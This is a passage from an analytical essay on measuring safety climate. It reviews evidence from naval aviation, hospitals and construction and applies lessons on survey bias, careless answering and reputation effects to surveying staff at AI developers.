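Both teams are now thinking of the same event, and each number stands for an action instead of a degree of agreement. Xu and colleagues recommend response options of this kind because people in different groups can interpret "strongly agree" differently. A second item could replace the break-in with a leak of customers' private messages. Scoring the two items separately would show whether a developer is careful about one kind of harm and careless about the other, a difference that a question about "safety" would hide.

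A survey could instead ask about a real event. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was developing, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security rules (OpenAI, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). The company also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and said the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

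But the teams did not all experience the same pause. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the new, secure systems first, so alignment researchers may have been back at work while colleagues were still waiting. The pause also came soon after the cyberattack on Hugging Face, so some staff may conclude that executives put safety first and others that they acted because they had been embarrassed. Asking about a hypothetical event avoids most of these problems, but people then have to guess.

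Concrete items have drawbacks too. Each covers only a small part of the climate, so a questionnaire needs many of them. And someone who tests every day whether a model can break into networks will still picture that danger more vividly than other respondents will.

### Distortions that affect one group more than another

Even when both groups understand a question in the same way, they may have different reasons to give higher or lower ratings. Specialists, for example, tend to have higher standards. An alignment researcher who knows what a thorough test looks like may give a manager a 3 where a product engineer would give a 4. If this affects every item, the invariance test won't detect it.

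Short scenarios that everyone rates can reveal the difference. For example, a fictional manager finds an unfinished safety check the day before a launch, delays for two days and then launches with the check three-quarters done. Suppose these are the average ratings:

| Team | Fictional manager | Own manager | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3.2 | 3.4 | +0.2 |
| Product | 3.8 | 3.6 | −0.2 |

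On the raw scores, the product team's manager rates 0.2 points higher. When each team's rating of its own manager is compared with its rating of the same fictional manager, the alignment team's manager rates 0.4 points higher. This correction assumes that people judge a fictional manager by the same standard as their own, and they may not, because they know the reasons their own manager gives for falling short. Using several scenarios allows a partial check, because teams that rank the fictional managers in different orders are not interpreting the scenarios the same way.

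Loyalty is a greater problem when comparing whole developers. A company's reputation may sway outsiders who grade it, but employees also have a stake in that reputation. At a developer that markets itself on safety, a critical answer could help its opponents, lower the value of the respondent's shares and mean admitting that joining was a mistake. Xu and colleagues make a similar point about managers in the chemical industry, for whom reporting that management neglects safety is close to admitting their own neglect. Loyalty could also bias answers the other way, because people who joined for the sake of safety may be the most bitter when the company falls short.

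An indirect question can estimate how many staff hide their criticism. The investigator gives a random half of the staff four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus "Executives here would release a model that had failed a safety test". Respondents report only how many statements are true, so nobody reveals an opinion about the fifth. If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, about 30% of staff believe it. If only 15% say so when asked directly, about half of those who believe it are hiding their view, and the investigator can compare that share between developers. If the counts have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points with 1,000 respondents and about 62 with 40, so the method is too imprecise for a single team.

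In small teams, people may worry less about the company's image than about their own anonymity. OpenAI's mission alignment team had seven members, and their team, rank and job could have identified most of them in a questionnaire. An outside organisation can collect the answers, ask for rank only in broad bands and withhold results for groups of fewer than ten. It also has to make sure that nobody can calculate the withheld results from the published ones. If it publishes an average of 3.8 for a department of 40 and 3.9 for the 33 people outside a seven-person team, anyone can calculate that the team averaged about 3.3, which is (40 × 3.8 − 33 × 3.9) / 7.

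These safeguards remove some of the detail that a known-groups test needs, because merging small teams into larger groups hides differences between their managers. They also work only if staff trust them. Staff who most fear retaliation have the most reason to give a bad manager a good score, so the worst climates may look better than they are, which would shrink the gap between groups.

Others protect themselves by not answering at all. Suppose half of a product team rates its manager 4.2 and half 3.0, for a true average of 3.6. If 30% of the satisfied people respond and 60% of the dissatisfied, the survey average will be:

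(0.3 × 4.2 + 0.6 × 3.0) / (0.3 + 0.6) = 3.4

An alignment team with the same opinions would score 3.6 if everyone responded, and the 0.2 gap would come from who answered. People who respond without reading the questions, as some did in a US Navy survey, can similarly distort a comparison if one team has more of them.

A non-response analysis starts by using company records to check whether the people who answered differ from the rest in rank, job or length of service. The investigator can then give more weight to answers from under-represented kinds of employees, and can check whether those who replied only after several reminders were more critical than those who replied at once. Neither step measures the views of people who never reply, who may think differently of the manager than colleagues of the same rank do. At the chemical company's 43% response rate, if respondents average 4.0, the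 true average could be anywhere from 2.3 (if everyone else would have answered 1) to 4.6 (if everyone else would have answered 5). Those extremes are implausible, but a follow-up survey of a few dozen randomly chosen non-respondents, with persistent personal requests, would narrow the range more than any amount of reweighting.

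## Results from aviation, hospitals and industry

Researchers have compared safety climate scores in other industries since Zohar's 1980 study of Israeli factories. They often find clear differences between industries and between individual worksites. Differences between broad types of organisation tend to be small, and units that have had an accident seldom score differently from units that haven't.

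### Naval aviators and hospital staff

One of the largest gaps comes from the 2001 survey of 15 California hospitals. Researchers from Stanford University and the Veterans Affairs hospital system in Palo Alto matched 23 of its questions with a US Navy questionnaire and compared the hospital staff with aviators from 226 squadrons. They chose naval aviation because it has a reputation for "high reliability", meaning dangerous work with few accidents. However, its accident rate per flight hour was over seven times that of US airlines.

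Problematic answers, which suggest the absence of a safety climate, made up 5.6% of the aviators' answers and 17.5% of the hospital staff's. If opinions follow a normal curve and both groups have the same cut-off for a problematic answer, that gap corresponds to a d of about 0.65. On the most extreme of the 23 questions, hospital staff gave 12 times as many problematic answers as aviators.

The gap was wider for high-hazard departments such as operating theatres and emergency departments, where 20.9% of answers were problematic. These departments do the hospital work most like flying, so the gap didn't arise simply from comparing pilots with office staff. Singer reports that the researchers chose the hospitals partly for their initiative in promoting patient safety, which should have narrowed the gap.

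Only about half of the hospital staff responded, compared with 85% of the aviators. But even if none of the non-respondents in the hospitals had given a problematic answer, the hospitals' rate of problematic answers would still have been almost 9%. A more serious weakness is that all 226 squadrons belong to one organisation, so the comparison can't separate safety climate from anything else that distinguishes the US armed forces from hospitals, such as military discipline or how they select people.

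Some of the same researchers repeated the comparison in 2007 with 16 questions and much larger samples. They surveyed 13,841 staff from 67 US hospitals, 5,511 from 30 federal Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals, and 14,854 naval aviators. The aviators' results were again about three times better on average, and were better on every question. Only one hospital matched the Navy's average.

Leaders and front-line staff also gave more similar answers in the Navy than in the hospitals. This may be because naval commanders know their units better than hospital managers do, but the same pattern would appear if aviators of every rank ticked "agree" whatever the question.

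Percentages of problematic answers are also hard to compare across countries. Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of scoring at 54 Chinese hospitals and found that 9.0% of answers were problematic on average, which is closer to the figure for American aviators than to the one for Californian hospital staff. The rate was 64.8% for fear of blame and punishment but only 2.8% for senior managers' engagement, so different questions would have given a very different average. Staff in some countries may also be more reluctant to criticise their managers.

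### How much careless answering could explain

The aviators' good scores would be weaker evidence of a good safety climate if many of them had not read the questions. *Identifying and Addressing the Limitations of Safety Climate Surveys* (O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues, 2011) examined 110,014 completed copies of the Navy questionnaire from 2000 to 2009. In 8.0% of them, the respondent gave the same rating to all 52 items analysed. Another 24.9% contained only two different ratings, and more than half had the same rating for at least 40 items.

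Some of these people may have sincerely agreed with everything, but many seem not to have been paying attention. Five further items were worded negatively, such as "Command leaders permit cutting corners to get a job done". After O'Connor and colleagues reversed the scores, 16% of the ratings of these items were unfavourable, compared with about 4.5% across the questionnaire. This is most likely because people who were agreeing with everything agreed with these items too. One item appeared twice, identically worded, and the two sets of answers correlated at only 0.69. Among people who finished within ten minutes, 48.6% gave the same rating to at least 45 items, compared with 28.3% of those who took longer.

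Uniform answers can also make a bad questionnaire look good. Researchers usually use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to check whether items belong together, and they tend to accept values above 0.7. In *An Evaluation of the Construct Validity of the Command Safety Assessment Survey*, Buttrey, O'Connor and colleagues (2010) picked sets of seven items at random from the same Navy data. These sets had alphas above 0.8, because nearly everyone gave nearly the same answer to every item.

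Uniform answering became more common over time. In 2000, the average respondent gave their most common rating to about 36 items, and by 2009 to more than 40. The Navy made the questionnaire compulsory in October 2004, and O'Connor and colleagues suspect that people who would have declined began to rush through it instead. The rule probably contributed, but the increase was gradual over the decade and did not occur only when the rule changed. Aviators also had to fill in the questionnaire repeatedly, along with other compulsory surveys, so they may have grown tired of it.

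Compulsion can't explain the original gap between aviators and hospital staff, because the Navy collected those answers between 1998 and 2001, when answering was not compulsory. The aviators in the 2007 comparison had to answer, and they still led by about the same ratio, three to one. The questions were not all the same, but compulsion doesn't seem to have made much difference to the gap.

Voluntary respondents can be careless too, so it is worth calculating how many careless aviators the original gap would require. Suppose that some aviators ticked "agree" throughout and so gave no problematic answers. Then:

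observed rate = (1 − careless share) × rate among everyone else

If 8% of the aviators answered carelessly, the rate among the rest was 5.6% / 0.92, or 6.1%. If 50% did, the rate was 11.2%. The rate would match the hospitals' 17.5% only if 68% of the aviators answered carelessly and every hospital employee answered carefully.

That last assumption is too generous to the hospitals. In *Nordic Safety Climate Questionnaire (NOSACQ-50)*, Kines, Lappalainen and colleagues (2011) surveyed 753 construction workers and excluded 93 of them (12%) because their answers to positive and negative items contradicted each other by at least two points on some page. Those workers had given written consent and filled in the form with a researcher present.

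Careless answering of this kind therefore probably explains only a small part of the aviators' lead. It may have reduced that lead on any negative questions, where automatic agreement counts as a problematic answer. A milder tendency to agree, spread across all aviators, is harder to rule out. The researchers could have tested for it with the short scenarios about fictional managers described earlier, but they compared only the ordinary answers.

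### Units with and without accidents

Within the Navy, uniform answering hides differences between squadrons. In *An Assessment of the Relationship Between Safety Climate and Mishap Risk*, O'Connor, Buttrey and colleagues (2011) tried to reduce this problem by using only the 23,442 questionnaires that had taken more than ten minutes and the 12 items with the most varied answers. They divided the squadrons' histories into 531 periods of up to nine months and found that a serious accident followed 70 of them.

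Most of the items didn't help predict accidents, and neither did the two summary scores the researchers built from them. Only three items entered their statistical models. For each of these, the table compares the 25% of periods with the highest scores with the other 75%.

| Item | Accident followed: highest quarter | Accident followed: the rest |
|---|---|---|
| The command closely monitors whether aircrew are qualified to fly | 10.4% | 14.1% |
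| Safety is an integral part of all flight operations | 8.8% | 14.7% |
| Someone who persistently breaks the rules will seriously jeopardise their career | 22.6% | 10.1% |

The first two differences are in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. The third is large and in the wrong direction. O'Connor and colleagues suggest that squadrons with more accidents had a culture of blame, which discourages people from admitting mistakes. But they proposed this after seeing the result, so by Cronbach and Meehl's standard it needs to be tested on new data. Squadrons that do more dangerous flying may also enforce the rules more strictly. Fighter squadrons were over-represented in the highest quarter, although the difference also appeared among fighter squadrons alone (26.2% to 10.8%).

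The researchers may have weakened the test by replacing each rating with its distance from the respondent's most common rating. Someone who answered 4 throughout and someone who answered 2 throughout would both score zero. This removes differences in how readily people tick "agree", but it also removes real differences in general satisfaction between squadrons. In their earlier technical report, Buttrey and colleagues acknowledged that the adjustment could remove important information.

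Results were no better in aircraft maintenance units. *Measuring Safety Climate in Aviation* (O'Connor, O'Dea and colleagues, 2011) describes two master's theses that used a related Navy questionnaire. Harris (2000) surveyed 977 maintenance staff in a Marine Corps air wing and found no significant relationship between scores and incidents. Hernandez (2001) surveyed 2,180 staff in 30 units and found no difference between units that had experienced a maintenance incident and those that had not.

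Hernandez's study is a direct known-groups test, but the questionnaire's failure in it is weak evidence against the questionnaire, because incidents are a poor guide to which units have a bad climate. Suppose that 15 units have a good climate and a 10% chance of an incident in a given year, while 15 have a bad climate and a 20% chance. On average, 4.5 units will have an incident, and two-thirds of those will have a bad climate. About 47% of the units without an incident will also have a bad climate. The difference in average score between units with and without incidents will therefore be only about 0.2 (0.67 − 0.47) times the difference between good and bad units. If good and bad units differ by 0.5 points, the units with and without incidents will differ by about 0.1, which a study of 30 units would be very unlikely to detect.

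Accidents can also change safety climate. Desai, Roberts and Ciavarelli (2006), also covered in the aviation review, analysed 6,361 responses from 147 naval squadrons. Squadrons that had more minor or moderately severe accidents in the previous two years had higher climate scores afterwards, perhaps because their commanders had put more effort into safety. Major accidents had no such effect. Safety climate at an AI developer could also improve after an incident. A researcher who put OpenAI in the group expected to score low because of the cyberattack on Hugging Face, and then surveyed its staff after the August 2026 security pause, might find a high score and wrongly conclude that the questionnaire was invalid.

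After their disappointing results, O'Connor and colleagues recommended testing questionnaires against workers' reports of their own safety behaviour instead of against accidents. This would provide far more data, but the same people would then supply both the climate score and the evidence for it, which was also a weakness of the church scale.

### Companies, professions and building sites

A survey of 1,308 Australian pilots also failed to distinguish between groups of pilots. According to O'Connor and colleagues' aviation review, pilots of scheduled airliners, charter flights and aerial work such as crop spraying and medical flights did not differ significantly on any part of the questionnaire. Australia's transport safety agency concluded that pilots share one professional climate wherever they work.

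That may be true, but an insensitive questionnaire would have given the same result. Only 26% of the pilots responded. The study also compared types of flying rather than employers, so if some charter firms are careful and others reckless, their average score could still match the airlines'.

McDonald, Corrigan and colleagues (2000) compared four European aircraft maintenance firms by surveying 622 maintenance staff, with a response rate of 78%. The firms' average scores differed, in line with what the researchers had learned from interviews and incident data. This is some of the strongest known-groups evidence in aviation because it doesn't rely on a single source. The researchers adapted their questionnaire from one that Díaz and Cabrera (1997) had used at three companies at a Spanish airport, where the scores also agreed with experts' ratings of the companies' safety.

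With so few companies, the correct ranking could be due to chance. A random ranking would be correct one time in 24 for four companies and one time in six for three.

McDonald and colleagues also found significant differences between occupations, and a strong professional subculture that was much the same in all four firms. AI researchers may also share a subculture across developers, since they often move between them and read each other's work. If so, alignment researchers at two developers may give more similar answers than the developers' overall averages suggest, and an investigator should compare people in the same profession as well as whole companies.

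Kelly and Patankar (2004) compared two American aviation companies and found a better safety climate at one of them, but that company's pilots and mechanics were also older and more experienced. The researchers attributed part of the difference to age and experience, but could not tell how much with only two companies.

In their Nordic construction survey, Kines and colleagues compared smaller units, namely building sites. Their questionnaire has seven scales covering, for example, managers' safety priorities, fair treatment after accidents, and workers' own acceptance of risk. Many items begin with "We who work here", so respondents describe the group instead of themselves. After removing careless respondents, the researchers compared 34 sites in Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden, each with at least eight respondents.

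Scores on all seven scales differed significantly between sites. The ICCs ranged from 0.08 to 0.19, with the highest for managers' priorities, compared with only 0.04 for workers' personal motivation to work safely. Climate is supposed to be shared among colleagues, while motivation varies more from person to person, so this pattern is good evidence that the questionnaire measures something about the site.

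The differences that Kines and colleagues found between sites are not evidence that their questionnaire measures safety climate. The researchers didn't predict which sites would score higher, so any difference would have counted as a success. A questionnaire about pay or the quality of the canteen would probably also have distinguished the sites. The sites were also in five countries, and some items worked differently from one country to another, so part of the difference between sites may be due to country or translation.

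In this study, sites with better climate scores reported fewer safety violations, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.66 depending on the scale. This makes it more likely that the scores reflect safety, but the data on violations came from the workers themselves. The study would have been stronger if inspectors had ranked the sites beforehand without seeing any answers.

### Two groups of American hospitals

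*Comparing Safety Climate Between Two Populations of Hospitals in the United States* tests whether safety climate differs much between 30 VA hospitals, which belong to one national system, and 69 other US hospitals. The two groups' scores overlapped substantially.

The researchers then used the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which splits the gap between two groups' average scores into two parts. One part is due to the groups having different kinds of people or workplaces. The other is due to similar people and workplaces having different scores in the two groups.

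Take two imaginary groups of hospitals and a single characteristic, whether someone works in a high-hazard department:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in high-hazard departments | 40% | 20% |
| Problematic answers in those departments | 20% | 24% |
| Problematic answers elsewhere | 14% | 16% |
| Problematic answers overall | 16.4% | 17.6% |

Group A does better by 1.2 percentage points overall. But it has more staff in high-hazard departments, where scores are worse. If it had Group B's mix of staff, its rate of problematic answers would be:

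0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 14% = 15.2%

The mix of staff therefore costs Group A 1.2 points (16.4 − 15.2), and its advantage among comparable staff is 2.4 points (17.6 − 15.2). The two parts add up to the overall advantage:

−1.2 + 2.4 = 1.2

The real analysis did the same with many characteristics at once. It predicted that the climate would be 1.4 percentage points better at the other US hospitals than at the VA hospitals. Differences in staff and facilities contributed −0.77 points to this gap, and differences in the effects of those characteristics contributed 2.2 points. The other hospitals' lead would therefore have been slightly larger if the two groups had been more alike in staff and facilities.

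The 2.2 points are not entirely a difference in safety climate, because they also include the effects of anything the researchers didn't measure. Some of the difference is also hard to interpret, because working at an urban or southern hospital was associated with a worse climate in the VA system but a better one elsewhere.

Either way, the gap is small. Naval aviators led the Californian hospital staff by almost 12 percentage points, more than eight times that gap. The researchers concluded that safety climate depends more on what individual hospitals do than on whether they belong to a national system.

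### How rarely researchers run the test

The 2011 aviation review covered 23 studies of safety climate questionnaires and found that only four had tested whether scores distinguish groups with different levels of safety. Of these, only Díaz and Cabrera's study showed that they do. The two naval maintenance theses did not, and neither did a study of 331 Taiwanese cabin crew, in which views of management's commitment to safety had no direct relationship with injuries.

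The count of one success in four attempts is slightly too pessimistic because O'Connor and colleagues left out the study by McDonald and colleagues, even though their review says its scores distinguished the four firms and agreed with incident data. Including it would make two successes in five attempts, which is still a poor record, though based on few studies. Failures may also be under-represented if researchers are less inclined to publish them, although about half of the 23 studies were theses, reports or conference papers, where negative results are more likely to appear.

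Tests against outcomes are still rare in other industries too, as the 2026 review by da Silva and colleagues showed.

### What carries over to AI developers

The table matches the contrasts from other industries with the closest equivalents at AI developers. The matches are only analogies.

| Contrast in another industry | Result | Closest contrast for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Naval aviators and hospital staff | Very large gap | AI developers and a different industry |
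| Four aircraft maintenance firms | Scores agreed with interviews and incident data | Individual developers |
| 34 building sites | Clear differences, but no predicted order | Teams under different managers |
| VA hospitals and other US hospitals | Small gap | Developers with different legal structures |
| Airline, charter and aerial-work pilots | No significant difference | People in one profession at different kinds of developer |
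| Maintenance units with and without incidents | No difference | Developers with and without disclosed incidents |

Groups defined by broad labels differ least in their scores. This makes it hard to validate a questionnaire by comparing public benefit corporations with other companies, or developers founded around safety with the rest. The gap between such groups is likely to be small even if the questionnaire works well, and with only six developers a small gap would be almost impossible to detect.

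Comparisons between industries have the opposite problem. Giving AI staff the Navy's questions would probably show a large gap between the two groups, but they differ in so many ways that a measure of discipline, morale or willingness to criticise the boss might show one too. Such a comparison could still be a useful benchmark for an instrument that has already passed better tests.

Differences by occupation and rank are also common, but they aren't good tests of a climate questionnaire. In *Safety climate in hospitals*, Glarcher, Kaiser and colleagues (2022) found small but significant differences between managers and other staff among 713 Austrian nurses and midwives. *Differences in Safety Climate Perception by Health Care Worker* covers 10,168 US health workers and reports more favourable views among groups including dentists and the self-employed. Self-employed people rate a workplace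 they run themselves, so their high scores may reflect their position more than safety.

The results support comparing teams that do similar work under different managers, like the two product teams discussed earlier. The building sites show that a questionnaire can detect differences between units of this size, and the maintenance firms show how to get independent evidence about which units should score higher. At an AI developer, one group of researchers would study launch records, interview staff and rank the teams before another group collected the survey answers.

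The Navy's experience also suggests that a developer that makes its staff complete 61 items every few months may get an excellent response rate but very little information. A short, voluntary questionnaire is likely to produce better answers, especially if managers tell staff what they did about the last results. The investigator should record how long each person takes and include a few negatively worded items to detect people who agree with everything. The investigator should also publish the rule for excluding careless answers in advance, along with the predictions.

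Hospital researchers have used a sampling method that would also suit small alignment teams. *An Overview of Patient Safety Climate in the VA* describes a survey that sampled every senior manager and physician but only 10% of other employees. At ten hospitals, it also sampled everyone in the high-hazard units. A developer with 50 alignment researchers and 5,000 other employees could survey all 50 researchers and a random 500 of the others. Alignment researchers would then make up 9% of the sample but only 1% of the staff, so the company's average would have to give each other employee's answers ten times the weight of a researcher's.

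## When groups are known only by reputation

The researchers who compared hospital staff with naval aviators chose the Navy for its reputation. Many known-groups tests start with a belief that one organisation is better at safety than another, and the instrument passes if its scores match that belief. This works as long as the belief rests on evidence of what the organisations do. But if everyone has heard the same stories about a company, the stories can influence both its group label and its score. Psychologists call this error criterion contamination.

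Labels and scores should agree to some extent. If a factory's managers put safety first, inspectors will rank the factory highly and workers will give it good scores for the same reason. The error comes from the part of a reputation that is outdated, exaggerated or wrong.

### What the judges had seen

Cronbach and Meehl show why it matters how much a judge has seen. They imagine checking whether counting the dots in a drawing is a sign of "compulsive rigidity" by comparing it with a psychiatrist's ratings. The psychiatrist has rated one easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be just as good a sign, so there is no reason to treat the rating as the right answer. They therefore expect a study to report how much contact the psychiatrist had with the patients. If several tests agree with the psychiatrist, Cronbach and Meehl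 conclude only that the tests and the ratings reflect some common factor. When judges rate companies, that factor could be reputation.

Zohar's 1980 study of 20 Israeli factories used safety inspectors as judges. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Organizational Climate and Safety* (2011) describes the method. Zohar gave a 40-item questionnaire to 20 production workers in each factory. The inspectors ranked the factories within each production category by their safety practices and accident-prevention programmes. Zohar then compared the inspectors' ranking with the ranking by climate score, using Spearman's rank correlation:

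ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of factories and d is the difference between a factory's two ranks. If a category had five factories and the two rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring factories, ρ would be 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Two random rankings of five factories would agree at least that well about 4% of the time. Zohar found that factories with better climate scores tended to have safety programmes that the inspectors judged to be better.

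Inspectors are better placed to judge factories than most raters are, because their job takes them inside. They also ranked factories within a category, so they could not favour one just because its kind of production was less dangerous. But it is unclear from the encyclopaedia's account whether they had visited every factory recently, read its accident records or relied partly on colleagues' opinions. It is also unclear whether the workers knew what the inspectors thought. Most production workers probably had little idea how their factory compared with its competitors, so a reputation known to both inspectors and workers is not the most likely problem here.

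Overlap in content is more likely. The questionnaire covered the status of the safety officer and safety committee and the importance of safety training, all of which could be part of an accident-prevention programme. A factory with an impressive programme could therefore get high ratings from both inspectors and workers, even if its supervisors ignored the rules whenever production fell behind.

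Workers in the same factory gave very similar answers. Glick later estimated the reliability of the factory averages at 0.981 out of 1. With 20 workers per factory, that implies an ICC of about 0.72, several times higher than in the later studies of hospitals and factories. This agreement doesn't rule out contamination, because workers who all believe the same flattering story would also agree.

A shared reputation is a more serious possibility in Díaz and Cabrera's airport study, *Safety climate and attitude as evaluation measures of organizational safety* (1997). According to the aviation review by O'Connor and colleagues, the 166 respondents worked for an airline's ground-handling division, a fuel company and the airport authority. Díaz and Cabrera asked 29 ground-handling experts to rate each company's level of safety, and the climate scores were consistent with these ratings.

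The review gives no details of what the experts had seen. They would be good judges if they had watched crews refuel aircraft, but would add little if they knew only which company people complained about. All three companies worked at the same airport, so experts and staff could easily have heard the same stories.

Averaging ratings from 29 experts doesn't solve this, because it removes only the errors they make independently. The design effect applies to judges as well as to members of a team. If the experts' errors correlated at 0.5 because they all knew the same reputation, the design effect would be 1 + 28 × 0.5 = 15, and the 29 experts would provide about as much information as two independent ones.

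Díaz and Cabrera also set out to relate the companies' climates to their accident rates. This second check is useful, but it isn't independent of the first if the experts based their ratings on the same accidents.

### The first "high reliability" organisations

The Navy's reputation for high reliability comes from a research project that began at Berkeley in the mid-1980s. The researchers had noticed that some organisations doing dangerous work had far fewer disasters than one might expect. *Advancing Organizational Reliability* (Roberts), an account by one of the project's founders, describes the original cases, which were the Navy's aircraft carriers, the US air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project* (Bourrier, 2011) reports that the researchers "decided upfront" that the organisations were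 highly reliable and never intended to test this on a large sample. *What do we really know about HROs* (Johnston) similarly describes the organisations as nearly free of errors "in the researchers' view in any case".

The researchers spent long periods observing daily work, but only after they had chosen the organisations. The sociologist Charles Perrow accused them of getting too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. Managers also knew about the project from the start, because it opened with a one-day workshop on the carrier USS *Carl Vinson* that people from all three organisations attended.

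Studying apparently successful organisations was a reasonable way to learn how they worked, but it could not establish that their habits made them safe. The researchers had no comparison group of organisations with bad records, which might have had the same habits. Roberts concedes that most research on high reliability still "selects on the dependent variable", meaning that researchers choose organisations because they already seem to have the outcome under study.

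Researchers also disagree about what the label means. In 1990, Roberts proposed calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, object that almost any organisation would qualify. A dangerous plant could in principle fail at any second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so a plant with a catastrophe every day would still count as highly reliable.

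Dulac and colleagues would instead compare accident rates for a particular activity over the same operating time. They say that aircraft carrier landings, a standard example of high reliability, have a relatively high accident rate by this measure. Landing on a carrier is also the hardest task a naval aviator has to perform, so the high rate doesn't show that carriers have a bad safety culture. But labelling carriers by accident rate instead of reputation might move them out of the high group.

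Other definitions disagree about whether an organisation needs a good safety record. Gene Rochlin, another of the founders, listed six criteria in 1993, several of which concern what society demands of an organisation. An organisation can face a demand for near-perfect safety without meeting it. PSNet (2019), a US government website on patient safety, requires a record of operating for long periods without serious accidents.

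Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that research on high reliability organisations confuses reliability with safety. Employees who reliably meet every deadline may do it by cutting corners. Hopkins (2014), in *Issues in safety science*, concludes that it is impossible to identify real high reliability organisations on which to test the theory. If Hopkins is right, known-groups studies cannot use "high reliability" as a group label.

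The label "high reliability organisation" can also be applied too widely. Bourrier writes that organisations worried about their image now want others to describe them this way. Roberts warns that even in the original research, the units studied may not have represented the organisations they belonged to. The Diablo Canyon plant belonged to the utility company PG&E, and Roberts lists the explosion of a PG&E gas pipeline in San Bruno among later failures of reliability. The plant's good reputation did not show how well the company maintained its pipelines. Similarly, an AI developer's reputation may come from its alignment researchers, while its product teams decide how carefully it launches most of its models.

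### Two errors that can cancel out

Labels based on reputation can cause two errors, one that shrinks the gap between groups and one that widens it. Suppose that staff average 4.2 at developers with a good safety climate and 3.4 at developers with a bad one, so the true gap is 0.8. The investigator labels the developers by reputation, and a quarter of those in each group belong in the other. The group averages are then:

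High group: 0.75 × 4.2 + 0.25 × 3.4 = 4.0

Low group: 0.25 × 4.2 + 0.75 × 3.4 = 3.6

Wrong labels have halved the gap to 0.4. More generally, if a share e of the labels in each group is wrong, the measured gap is (1 − 2e) times the true gap.

Now suppose that reputation also affects the answers. Staff at developers with a good reputation answer 0.2 points too favourably, and staff at developers with a bad reputation answer 0.2 points too harshly. Because the investigator used reputation to form the groups, the first bias raises the whole high group and the second lowers the whole low group. Together they add 0.4 to the gap:

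observed gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap + reputation bias = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.8

An investigator who predicted a gap of 0.8 would find exactly that and might conclude that the labels were accurate and the questionnaire unbiased. Both conclusions would be wrong. Many other combinations produce the same gap:

| Wrong labels in each group | Gap due to safety climate | Gap due to reputation | Observed gap |
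|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 25% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the last row, the labels are no more accurate than chance, and the whole gap comes from reputation. Researchers can't tell from the group averages which row is true. A larger survey wouldn't help, because it would only estimate the same misleading gap more precisely.

Shared reputation is more dangerous than wrong labels alone, because it can make a worthless instrument look good, while wrong labels only make a good instrument look worse than it is. A questionnaire that measured only reputation might pass the test as often as a valid one. The ratio in the earlier calculation with Bayes's rule would then be 1, and a pass would not change the odds that the questionnaire was valid.

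If disappointed staff make the bias run the other way, both errors shrink the gap, and a valid questionnaire could fail.

### How reputation gets into the scores

A rater's general impression of a company can affect every score they give it. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named this the halo effect in 1920, after studying army officers' ratings of their men. The officers were supposed to judge qualities such as physique, intelligence and leadership separately, but men rated highly for one tended to be rated highly for the others, more consistently than Thorndike thought plausible.

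The same thing happens when people rate companies. For *Fortune* magazine's ranking of America's most admired companies, executives, directors and financial analysts rated companies on eight attributes, including product quality and responsibility to the community. Brown and Perry, in *Removing the Financial Performance Halo from Fortune's "Most Admired" Companies* (1994), showed that past financial results strongly influenced these ratings. They proposed a statistical correction that predicts each rating from the company's finances and keeps only the difference between the actual and predicted ratings.

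For example, if a company's finances predict a score of 7.5 for community responsibility and the raters give it 7.8, the corrected score is +0.3. If profitable companies really do treat their communities better, the correction removes that difference along with the halo effect.

An expert who admires a developer's research might likewise give it too much credit for listening to its staff. Any panel that knows which company it is grading runs this risk, including the AI Safety Index's panel.

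Employees' pride in their company can directly affect questionnaire scores. O'Connor and colleagues describe a survey of 399 staff at a US aviation company. The survey used separate scales for pride in the company and for safety. This was sensible, because including the pride items in a total safety score would have given a popular employer a higher score.

An investigator who measures pride can estimate how much of the gap in safety climate between two developers it might explain. Suppose one developer scores 0.8 points higher than another on safety climate and 1 point higher on pride, and within each developer, each extra point of pride is associated with a climate score 0.4 points higher. Comparing people with equal pride then leaves a gap of 0.4. But staff may be proud of the company because it has a good safety climate, and the adjustment would then remove part of a real difference.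 The investigator should therefore report the gap both with and without the adjustment.

A company with a reputation for safety recruits people who already believe in that reputation. If they then insist on careful testing, the company may come to deserve it, and the resulting difference in safety culture between it and other companies is real. A difference in scores is misleading only if the questionnaire measures the beliefs recruits brought with them.

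Comparing recent recruits with longer-serving staff can help show whether a gap between developers reflects reputation or experience. Someone who joined last month knows the company mainly by reputation, while someone who has worked there for two years has seen what managers do when a test is unfinished. If two developers' scores differ by 0.8 among recent recruits but only 0.3 among longer-serving staff, reputation probably explains much of the gap. If the gap grows with length of service, experience is a better explanation. Departures can distort this comparison too, so it is better to survey the same recruits when they arrive and again a year later.

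Questions drawn from studies of admired organisations give those organisations a built-in advantage. Beus (2019) points out that many safety climate questionnaires leave out relevant content and include irrelevant content.

The Navy's questionnaire may be an example. According to O'Connor and colleagues, it was based on research into high reliability organisations, and aircraft carriers were among the first organisations studied. The aviators may therefore have outscored hospital staff partly because the questions described habits that researchers had first seen in naval aviation. Hospitals may have safe habits that the questions didn't cover.

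This is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Whether leaders let people cut corners, for example, is as relevant to a hospital as to a squadron. But the comparison would be more convincing with items from a source unconnected to the Navy.

Zohar's method was better because the questionnaire items were based on accident records. They described practices that earlier research had found to distinguish factories with many accidents from those with few. An investigator who based a questionnaire on Anthropic's published policies would learn very little from finding that Anthropic scored highest.

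### The bootstraps argument

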